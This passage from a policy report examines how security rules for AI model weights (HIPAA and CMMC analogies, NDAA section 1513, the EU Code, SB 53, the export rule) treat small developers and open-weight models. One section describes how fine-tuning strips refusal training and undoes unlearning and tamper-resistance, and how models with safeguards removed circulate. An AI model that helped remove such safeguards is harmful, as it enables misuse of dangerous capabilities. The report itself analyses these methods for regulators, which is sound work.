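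A second round of audits in 2016 and 2017 produced similar results on security. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) covers 166 health-care organisations and 41 "business associates", the outside firms that handle patient data for them. Auditors checked security at 63 of the health-care organisations. Only 14% of those 63 had substantially met the duty to analyse their risks, and 94% had failed to manage those risks adequately. Business associates did slightly better, at 17% and 88%. The comparison is by type of organisation, so it does not show whether small ones did worse.

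These were desk audits, in which officials read documents that the organisations sent in. A firm with decent security may have failed because it lacked paperwork, and the audits would not have revealed weak systems at a firm with good paperwork. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* found that the audits tested only eight of 180 requirements, and that none of the eight concerned physical or technical security. Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) reported that, as of November 2024, the Office for Civil Rights had done no audits since 2017.

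The audits are good evidence that promises to comply are unreliable when nobody checks them. They don't show how much checking would reduce theft, because none compared break-ins at audited and unaudited firms. They are a reason not to let developers of dangerous AI models, large or small, certify their own compliance. They are weaker evidence on whether small developers need closer checking than large ones.

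### What compliance costs a small firm

The best official figures for a small firm come from the Pentagon's CMMC rule of October 2024. The amounts below are rounded.

| What the firm must do | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Certify itself against the 15 basic requirements, per year | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Assess itself against all 110 requirements, per three years | $37,000 | $49,000 |
| Pass an outside assessment against all 110, per three years | $105,000 | $118,000 |

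An outside assessment works out to about $35,000 a year for a small firm. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $12 million, but 3.5% for a workshop that earns $1 million. A firm with $500 million in revenue would pay less than 0.01%. The Pentagon estimated that the basic certification would cost small firms more than large ones even in dollars, because it expected small firms to hire outside help.

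The figures leave out the cost of the controls themselves, because contractors already had to have them. A firm that had signed its contracts without installing the controls would pay much more. The Pentagon did estimate the cost of the 24 extra requirements in the top tier, because those were new. It estimated that a small firm would pay $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year afterwards. Over three years, that averages about $1.4 million a year, or 12% of revenue for the company with $12 million in revenue.

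Assessments therefore cost less than the security measures they check, so relief that only lowers assessment costs will not help much if a firm has to defend itself against a foreign state. A small AI developer would face the same problem under RAND's SL3.

Critics of CMMC warn that such costs will drive small firms out of defence work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the number of small businesses with Pentagon contracts fell by 43% between fiscal years 2011 and 2020. But the Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts only in November 2025, so at most it led a few firms to leave in anticipation during that period. The older security clause may have contributed to the fall, as may mergers and the bundling of small contracts into large ones. The total value of small businesses' contracts rose over the same period.

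The effect on AI start-ups is even harder to predict. A machine shop that leaves defence work can make car parts instead, but a start-up whose only product is a dangerous model has no other business to turn to. The start-up can, however, often raise money from investors in a way that a machine shop cannot.

### Relief that keeps the duty

A government can make security cheaper for small firms without exempting them from it. The most promising way is to let them work in an environment that someone else has already secured. A defence contractor can keep its controlled information with an approved cloud provider and "inherit" the provider's guards, locked server rooms and network monitoring, which then count toward its own compliance. The contractor remains responsible for its staff, their accounts and their laptops. The US Army has begun a pilot that offers small contractors such an environment.

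In its HIPAA audits, the HHS Office for Civil Rights found that many organisations relied on outside companies to analyse their risks, and that those companies often did the job badly. Other organisations wrongly assumed that a security product they had bought met every requirement. A hosting contract should therefore list which duties the provider performs and which stay with the tenant.

The 40-person company with the hacking model and $12 million in revenue might have three options (all figures are invented). To protect the model on its own, it would need ten specialists at $400,000 each. It could instead join a shared facility, which costs $8 million a year to run, split among eight tenants, but it would still need two specialists of its own. If it were exempt, it would buy only basic security, which costs $200,000.

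| Arrangement | Yearly cost to the company | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Protects the model alone | $4.0 million | 33% |
| Rents space in the shared facility | $1.8 million | 15% |
| Rents space, and the government pays half the fee | $1.3 million | 11% |
| Exempt, basic security only | $0.2 million | 2% |

Suppose the stronger arrangements cut the yearly chance of a theft from 2% to 0.5%. The shared facility costs $1.6 million a year more than an exemption, so it is worthwhile if a theft would do more than about $107 million of damage ($1.6 million divided by 1.5%). If the company protects the model alone, the threshold rises to about $253 million. A subsidy changes who pays, but not whether the protection is worthwhile for society. The theft of a model that can help criminals break into hospital networks could easily do $107 million of damage, but the theft of one that sorts invoices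 probably wouldn't, so an exemption is the better choice for the invoice model.

If housing eight models together drew more attackers and raised the chance of a theft to 1%, a theft would have to cause more than $160 million in damage to justify the cost.

Sharing assessments is another way to save money. FedRAMP lets federal agencies reuse one approval of a cloud service instead of each reviewing it from scratch. Congress has also told the Pentagon to set up a voluntary repository of supplier information by January 2027 and to consider whether the repository could hold compliance certificates, according to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA*. A small AI evaluator with five large customers could pass one thorough assessment instead of filling in five questionnaires. The customers would have to accept the result, and a mistake by the assessor would mislead all five.

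Extra time helps firms that could eventually meet a requirement but can't yet. HHS's proposal would give health-care organisations 240 days to comply, while NRHA, which represents rural health-care providers, asked for at least three years and a phased start. CMMC lets a contractor win a contract after meeting most of the 110 requirements if it meets the rest within 180 days. One small provider in the HIPAA audits had an inadequate risk analysis in 2010, a much better one in 2013 and a thorough one in 2015. This improvement is encouraging for clinics, but it took five years, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. A developer training a dangerous model needs the essential protections before training ends, and can delay only the less urgent ones.

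Free advice costs little to provide and is probably underrated. According to Rinker, the most common cause of problems in the 2012 HIPAA audits was that the organisation did not know about the requirement, which accounted for 30% of all findings and 27% of security findings. HHS now offers a free tool to help smaller organisations assess their risks, and the National Security Agency gives defence contractors some network protection at no charge. The auditors also found firms that knew the rule but lacked the money or will to follow it, and advice will do little for them.

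Governments can also cut paperwork unrelated to security. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 exempts companies new to defence work from some rules on cost data and business systems, as Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains. A start-up could put the money it saves towards meeting CMMC.

### AI security in defence contracts

The same act extends the Pentagon's approach to AI developers. Section 1513, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the Pentagon must then add the framework to its procurement regulations and CMMC, so that the requirements bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it.

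OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* notes that the section covers model weights, source code and training data. The framework must address theft, tampering, risks from staff and suppliers, and incident reporting. It must also take into account the danger of slowing progress, according to ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision.

How section 1513 will treat small developers is still undecided. The department must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It could use that discretion to set lighter requirements for small firms or for low-risk models. CMMC's design suggests the second option, since it grades contractors by the information they hold.

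The section creates no new duty for contractors until the department writes the framework into its regulations, which it was not publicly known to have done by early December 2026. A companion provision, section 1512, gave the department 180 days, until mid-June, to adopt its own AI security policy, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. It also required the department to report to Congress by 31 August on how it secures its AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, published three weeks before that deadline. It is unclear whether the department delivered the report.

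Earlier contract rules give reason to be cautious about the timetable. According to Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*, many companies accepted the Pentagon's previous security clauses without spending the time and money to understand them, while those that prepared early gained an advantage over competitors. Contractors had to meet the 110 requirements by the end of 2017, but the Pentagon did not start phasing in CMMC's checks until nearly eight years later. With a similar delay, several generations of AI models would be released before checks began. Section 1513, like any purchasing rule, will also not apply to a company that sells only to private customers.

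## How weight-protection rules treat models meant for publication

The security rules for hospitals, card payments and defence contractors are all designed for information that is meant to stay secret. An open-weight developer protects its weights for a few months and then publishes them. A weight-protection rule therefore has to specify when the developer's duty to protect its weights ends, and whether a closed model still needs protection once anyone can download a better one.

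The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and a US export rule of January 2025 all exempt published weights. The Code and the export rule also exempt closed models that are weaker than a public one. Exempting these closed models makes sense as far as theft is concerned. However, the Code's version is vague about how to compare two models, and it also waives protections that have little to do with theft.

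### The months before release

A duty to prevent the theft of a model's weights matters a good deal until the developer publishes them, after which it has no purpose. For example, an open-weight developer might finish training a model in March and plan to publish it in June. In the meantime, it tests the model, trains it to refuse harmful requests and decides whether to release it.

A model stolen before testing is finished may have dangerous capabilities that the developer has not yet found. If testers later discover that it is unexpectedly good at writing malware, the developer can retrain it, publish a weaker version or cancel the release, but none of this changes the stolen copy. The stolen copy also lacks the published model's refusal training. How much this helps the thief depends on how easily people can remove that training, which the next section discusses.

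Developers never intend to release some versions of a model. Testers may use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, to find out the worst the model can do. The EU Code (full text reproduced unofficially in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*) expects evaluators to get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. That version is still sensitive after the release, because the developer published a different one.

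The Code's examples of safety measures also include limiting access to vetted users and holding back the weights at first. A developer might sell access through an API for three months, watch for abuse, and publish the weights only if it finds little. This works only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime, so the developer needs security as much as a closed developer does during those months.

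### The European Code

Commitment 6 of the Code, which covers theft and unauthorised access, requires a signatory to protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A company that stops selling a closed model must therefore keep protecting the archived weights until it deletes them. Publishing one version presumably does not end the duty for the others, since "model" means whichever version is relevant in context under the Code's glossary.

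The clause does not specify who has to make the weights available, so the developer's duty to protect them also ends if a thief posts them on a public website. That is reasonable, since the weights are no longer secret, but it means that a serious enough security failure can release the developer from the requirement.

The other clause exempts a model from Commitment 6 altogether if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. On a literal reading, a leaked model would also count as downloadable.

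Neither clause affects the rest of the Code. A signatory that publishes its weights must still assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. A signatory with an exempt closed model would apparently still have to report a theft of the weights within five days of learning about it, because that duty comes from a separate commitment. The Code also cannot override the AI Act's own cybersecurity duty. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a company that relies on the exemption takes some legal risk.

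### California's "unreleased" weights

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", but the text of the act in AGORA does not define "unreleased". For an open-weight model, it is reasonably clear that the duty ends when the developer publishes the weights. It is less clear whether the term covers the weights of a closed model such as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November without releasing its weights.

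The sensible reading is that a closed model's weights are still "unreleased" after the model goes on sale. "Unreleased" describes the weights rather than the product, and the act uses a different term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. On the opposite reading, California would stop asking about the security of most closed models on the day they went on sale, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. It is less clear whether weights count as unreleased when a developer licenses them to ten companies under confidentiality agreements.

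California has no exemption for closed models that are weaker than a public one, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't let a developer dismiss a risk on the grounds that a downloadable model would give the same answer. The definition excludes information that a model provides if people can find it in similar form elsewhere, but only in "a source other than a foundation model", wording that also appears in the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

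### The export rule of January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, aimed to control where the most advanced chips and models go. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would normally refuse one. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories did not need a licence if the recipient met security conditions. Selling access through an API did not require one either.

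The bureau imposed no controls on published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and judged that for now the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It also did not control closed models below that threshold, because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered such models too, so controls would have achieved nothing.

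The rule also exempted closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the comparison used training operations, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would have been exempt. Developers could classify their own models or ask the bureau to do it.

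The AI Diffusion Rule never had much practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it. The department planned to publish a formal notice of the rescission shortly, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the department promised a replacement only "in the future".

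In February 2026, the bureau sent the White House a final rule that seems to have included a partial repeal, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). No later repeal or replacement was publicly known by early December 2026, so the provision on weights apparently remains in the regulations but is not enforced. Newer export-control proposals are discussed later, alongside government review of open-weight models.

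| | Published weights | Closed model weaker than a public one | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 6 | Duty ends on publication | Exempt | In use, voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Not "unreleased", so outside the duty | Covered | In force |
| US export rule | No control | Exempt, judged by training compute | Unenforced since May 2025 |

### From Monday to Wednesday

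The threshold for exempting weaker closed models rises whenever anyone publishes a better model. Suppose Developer B from the earlier examples, which trained a closed model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, has signed the European Code. The scores below are invented.

| Measure | B's closed model | Best open model on Monday | New open model on Tuesday | B's position on Tuesday if only this measure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
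| General ability | 70 | 65 | 78 | Exempt |
| Breaking into networks | 80 | 60 | 72 | Covered |
| Laboratory biology | 50 | 45 | 60 | Exempt |
| Average of the three scores | 67 | 57 | 70 | Exempt |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | Covered |

On Monday, B's model beats the best open model on every measure, so B must protect it. On Tuesday, another company publishes a stronger open model. If "capabilities" means general ability, B's model is now inferior and Commitment 6 no longer applies to it. B doesn't need anyone's approval and doesn't have to wait. On Wednesday, B fine-tunes its model and raises its general score to 80. The new version is better than Tuesday's open model, so B must protect it.

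In practice, B would be unwise to drop its protections as soon as the new open model appears. It would first have to test that model properly, and the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most risk evaluations. B is probably also training a successor that will need protection. A company that usually has one of the best models therefore gains very little from the exemption. It mainly helps companies whose models always trail the open ones, probably including many small developers.

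The line between exempt models and the rest may also move quickly. Open models trail closed ones by two to five months, according to the Hugging Face figures cited in the first section. If that gap holds, a closed model that leads the field when it goes on sale could become exempt within six months, while its developer is still selling it.

### Which capability to compare

Tuesday's result depends entirely on which row of the table B uses, and Commitment 6 does not specify one. The same problem would arise with real models. In Amazon's published scores, Fable 5.2 leads the open-weight Ergo by one point in software engineering and by 52 points on very long tasks. A slightly better open release could exempt Fable 5.2 if only software engineering counted, but not if long tasks counted too.

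A security comparison should cover each dangerous ability separately. A thief who wants to break into networks has a good reason to steal B's model on Tuesday, because it scores 80 and the free model scores 72. Averages hide this difference, and they are especially misleading when the open model's developer has removed dangerous material from its training data. That model could be better at almost everything and still know less about pathogens than a mediocre closed model.

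The Code already contains a better test, for deciding when a signatory may do less risk assessment because a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Apart from negligible or harmless differences, the model must score no higher than the existing one on benchmarks of general ability and of each relevant risk. The signatory must also know of no other reason to think the model is riskier, allow a margin for error, and justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office. B's model would fail this test against Tuesday's open model because of its network score. But Commitment 6 does not refer to the test, and the list of contents for that report does not include a justification for using the Commitment 6 exemption. A company could therefore argue for a looser comparison, though the AI Office might well disagree.

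The glossary narrows the exemption by requiring comparisons under Commitment 6 to use a single version of each model, so B can't use the weakness of its ordinary version to claim an exemption for a version tuned for hacking. It also defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Read literally, this means no one can base an exemption on a small open model below that class, however good it is at one dangerous task.

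Comparing every ability against a single open model can also protect weights that don't need it. Suppose a second open model scores 85 at breaking into networks and poorly at everything else. An attacker could use it for hacking and the first open model for the rest, so stealing B's weights would add little to what they could download for free. The rule would still cover B, because neither open model beats B's on every ability. A rule-maker should still prefer this strict test, because protecting too much wastes some of B's money, while protecting too little can put a dangerous model into circulation permanently.

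Training compute, which the export rule used, is easier to check but can understate or overstate a model's capability. Tuesday's model took less compute than B's and is better in most respects. Conversely, an open model trained wastefully could release stronger closed models from control. The rule apparently applied regardless of who published the open model, so a Chinese company's release could have loosened American controls on American models.

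### Why a weaker closed model can need less protection

The argument for the exemption is that stealing what is free gains nothing, so preventing such a theft prevents very little harm.

In the previous section's invented example, a place in a shared secure facility was worth its cost if a theft would do more than about $107 million of damage. Suppose attackers could do $500 million of damage with the stolen model. If a free model would let them do $450 million of that damage without it, the theft adds only $50 million and the facility isn't worth its cost. If the free model is weaker at hacking and would let them do only $300 million, the theft adds $200 million and the facility is worth its cost.

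Comparing a model's abilities with those of freely available models is a better basis for an exemption than company size, because a small firm must still protect its weights if its model can do something no freely available model can. This holds only if the comparison is honest and covers the dangerous abilities.

However, the argument applies only to copying, and Commitment 6 covers more than that. Its recommended controls include basic measures such as multifactor login, staff vetting, and checks for tampering with training data. An exempt model loses all of these protections. If an intruder alters B's model so that it writes code with hidden flaws, B's customers suffer the same harm whether or not a better model is available for download.

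A better rule would waive only the measures aimed at copying, such as limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This would save less than it appears to, because many controls, such as restricting who can access the weights, protect against both theft and tampering.

### What a small developer below the line should still protect

Suppose the 40-person company with the model for breaking into networks sells access to firms that use it to test their own defences. If someone publishes an open model that is better at every kind of hacking, the company no longer has much reason to pay for SL3 protection of its main model, at least for the public's sake.

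The developer's customer records may now be the most dangerous thing it holds. They could include lists of unfixed weaknesses that the model found in customers' networks, which an attacker could use without needing a hacking model.

| What the company holds | Why it still matters | Sensible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' test results, prompts and passwords | They give an attacker a direct way into customers' networks | Encryption, early deletion, multifactor login |
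| The model that customers use | An intruder could make it miss certain flaws | Two people approve each change; regular checks against a trusted copy |
| Specialised and test versions | One may still beat every open model at a particular task | SL3, or deletion when the work ends |
| The next model, still in training | It may be stronger than anything public | Protection in place before training ends |
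| Accounts and keys for publishing models | An attacker could publish a poisoned file in the company's name | Physical security keys, prompt cancellation of leaked ones |

Most of these measures are cheap compared with guarding the main weights to SL3. The exceptions are the specialised versions and the next model, which may need the full protection the company hoped to avoid. The company can limit that cost by deleting old versions promptly and by renting space in a secure facility only while it trains or stores a model that is better than open models at a dangerous task.

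The company also has to notice when its position changes. It should record which open model it used for the comparison, which tests it ran and when, and repeat the tests after each round of fine-tuning. A few weeks of extra training could make its model the best available at one kind of attack while the company is still storing it with basic security.

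## Whether safeguards survive once weights are downloaded

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its monitoring, account bans and filters no longer apply to downloaded copies, and it cannot recall those copies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned all users to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

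A developer can publish the weights with a guard model, a second model that screens prompts and answers, but anyone who downloads them can choose not to run it. Tse and colleagues still recommend guard models because they prevent accidents and give honest companies something to build on.

Only two kinds of protection are included in downloaded weights. One is trained refusal, where the model could answer a dangerous question but has learned to decline. The other is missing knowledge, where the model never learned the answer or later training removed it.

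### Trained refusals

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it knows in place, so more training can undo the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its scores on a set of hard science questions.

Most users could not strip the refusals from a model themselves, but one skilled team can do it and post the result for everyone else. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosted thousands of open models with their safeguards removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. A regulator should assume that such a copy of any popular model will appear.

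Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals, so a bank that adapts a model to its own paperwork may unknowingly make it less safe. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows as models get larger. If so, tests of models as released are most misleading for the largest models.

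### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. One of the best known, RMU, trains the model so that hazardous text produces random activity inside the network while other text is processed as before.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the unlearning method RMU with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The treated model became very bad at predicting medical text. When they fine-tuned it on medical papers, its errors fell steeply almost at once, which suggests that RMU had only blocked access to the knowledge, not removed it. Tse and colleagues describe a case in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject.

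### Training a model to resist modification

In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning while training the model and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks make little progress.

Researchers who develop these defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights and usually covers several examples, so the gap between these figures is smaller than it looks. But outside researchers also try attacks that the developers did not train against, and defences that stop one kind of fine-tuning often fail against another. Defences that last longer tend to reduce the model's fluency and general knowledge.

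Circuit breaking, a related method, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that it worked well against prompts designed to get around safeguards, but that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* is mainly about data filtering, which removes hazardous text before training so the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to filter out biology text that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. In the stricter version, a program dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed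 the flagged documents in the final stage and let the innocent ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

When the researchers attacked their own filtered models, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. That is more than ten times as much as the earlier defences tested for comparison withstood.

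The main weakness of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested is that they can still use information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore use knowledge it did not learn in training. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The weakness matters less where the documents are easy to find, since a person with the same search tool could read them without the model.

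The 10,000-step attack needed little computing power. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but argue that good training material is the real obstacle, because the dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. The need for such material would stop an amateur, but probably not a government with its own biologists.

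The result may also not apply to the models people use, because O'Brien and colleagues never trained their models to follow instructions and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original version of their main test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess.

Rathi and Radford provide the most encouraging evidence about scale, though their models were small, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30, and both methods worked better on larger models. An attacker needed 13 times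 as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the lost ability as with RMU. However, as models grew, the fine-tuning an attacker needed shrank in proportion to the original training.

No published 2026 study appears to have tested filtering on a language model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026 by the American start-up Thinking Machines, has 975 billion, about 140 times as many.

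OpenAI's gpt-oss, a larger model, offers some discouraging evidence. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text OpenAI had not cut in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving the text is a much weaker treatment than removing it, so this result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*. But it does mean that a regulator can learn very little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data unless the developer also says how much it removed and what effect that had.

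Developers of biological models, which learn from gene or protein sequences instead of text, already rely on filtering training data. The makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says they did so before anyone had established how well filtering resists tampering. It also cites a finding that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities.

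Other researchers are trying to use the hazardous text instead of discarding it. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether using it during the first stage of training can make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject. Another approach gathers the dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network, which the developer leaves out of the release. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale.

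Filtering training data is less useful against hacking. It seems to work on distinct bodies of fact but poorly on general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive. Hacking skill is hard to separate from the ordinary programming and defensive security work that customers pay for. Some developers also teach it on purpose. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Removing documents would not remove an ability the model gained through practice.

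### OpenAI's worst-case test

None of these methods is reliable, so a developer needs to know what its model could do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues describe the attempt in unusual detail.

The researchers defined an attacker who has skilled engineers, good training software, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They then played that role using OpenAI's own training methods. They removed the model's refusals, trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and trained another on capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

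On a biology test about planning and carrying out attacks, the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, but after hostile fine-tuning it scored higher than human experts. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability. The model was still well below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

Overall, the modified gpt-oss model was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means that a model can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran four more biology tests, on which the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High"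 in biology, chemistry or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so the test understates what those models could do and probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. That error makes the test more cautious. A bigger concern is that OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, chose the attacker, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against other available models, a standard that changes whenever someone releases a better one.

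### What other developers disclosed

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks but presented no comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

Z.AI came closest to a public safety process in 2026. On 14 August, it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security firms access first. Z.AI also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities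 in 269 open-source projects. A researcher at Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation that later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, told reporters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

Defenders had a two-week head start, but the restrictions on who could use the most sensitive features no longer applied to anyone with a downloaded copy. It is also unclear whether the testers modified the model. In November, the framework that Z.AI co-wrote described worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. Z.AI's account of GLM-5.3 mentions evaluation by security partners "in controlled settings" but no such test.

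Thinking Machines released Inkling's full weights on 15 July but held back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company promises robust safety testing, staged releases and research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence. But Willison (2026) found Inkling's model card, where developers usually describe such tests, much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

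| Model | What the developer made public | What this reveals about a modified copy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Results after hostile fine-tuning in biology and hacking, partly checked by outsiders | A good deal, for the kinds of attack that OpenAI tried |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Two-week delay, testing by security partners, hacking scores, list of flaws found | That the model is already a capable hacker, but not how much further training would add |
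| Inkling (July 2026) | Short model card, general account of the company's approach | Very little |

Mistral's published refusal rate for Large 4 likewise describes only the model as shipped.

Inkling also shows how close such models are to existing legal thresholds. It has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This estimate is rough because the formula is meant for text, and Inkling was also trained on images, sound and video. If the estimate is right, European law requires Thinking Machines to evaluate the model, regardless of how much it publishes.

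### What a rule could demand

A rule that demanded tamper-proof safeguards would amount to a ban on open release, because nobody knows how to build them. Requiring a high refusal rate would be easy to meet and nearly worthless. A more sensible rule would require developers to test the model after a serious attempt to make it dangerous. Before publishing the weights, a developer would have to:

- state what attacker it has in mind, including that attacker's skill, money and data
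- remove the refusals, then try to improve the model in each dangerous field, with search tools and reference documents available
- report how capable the model became and how much work that took
- give an outside tester full access to the weights to try other attacks

The result that matters is how useful the model is to an attacker, such as a bioterrorist, after hostile fine-tuning. How easily its refusals can be removed matters little by comparison. The developer would also compare the result with what attackers can already download, which the next section covers.

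Europe's Code of Practice already calls on signatories to draw out a model's abilities with techniques that include fine-tuning, and to match what the relevant attackers could do. But the Code is voluntary and covers only models with systemic risk, so a smaller model tuned for hacking could fall outside it.

### What the tests would cost a small developer

Computing is cheap for a small model, but building test material and imitating a well-funded attacker are not. The table applies the figures above to the hypothetical 40-person company with $12 million in revenue, assuming its model is about the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. The estimates exclude salaries, and larger models would cost more.

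| Test | Approximate cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning attack | $140 | Almost nothing |
| 50 variations in each of three dangerous fields | $20,000 | 0.2% |
| The same, with new test and training material | $220,000 | 1.8% |
| An attacker as well funded as the one OpenAI imagined | $1 million or more | 8% or more |

Most small developers should not need the last two rows. Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. As an inexpensive first check, a developer could compare a version of its model without refusals with the best free models in each dangerous field, and stop there if its model is far behind in all of them. The 40-person company's model would fail that check on hacking, even if it were modest at everything else. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model could rely on the original developer's worst-case results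 and test only what its own training might have changed.

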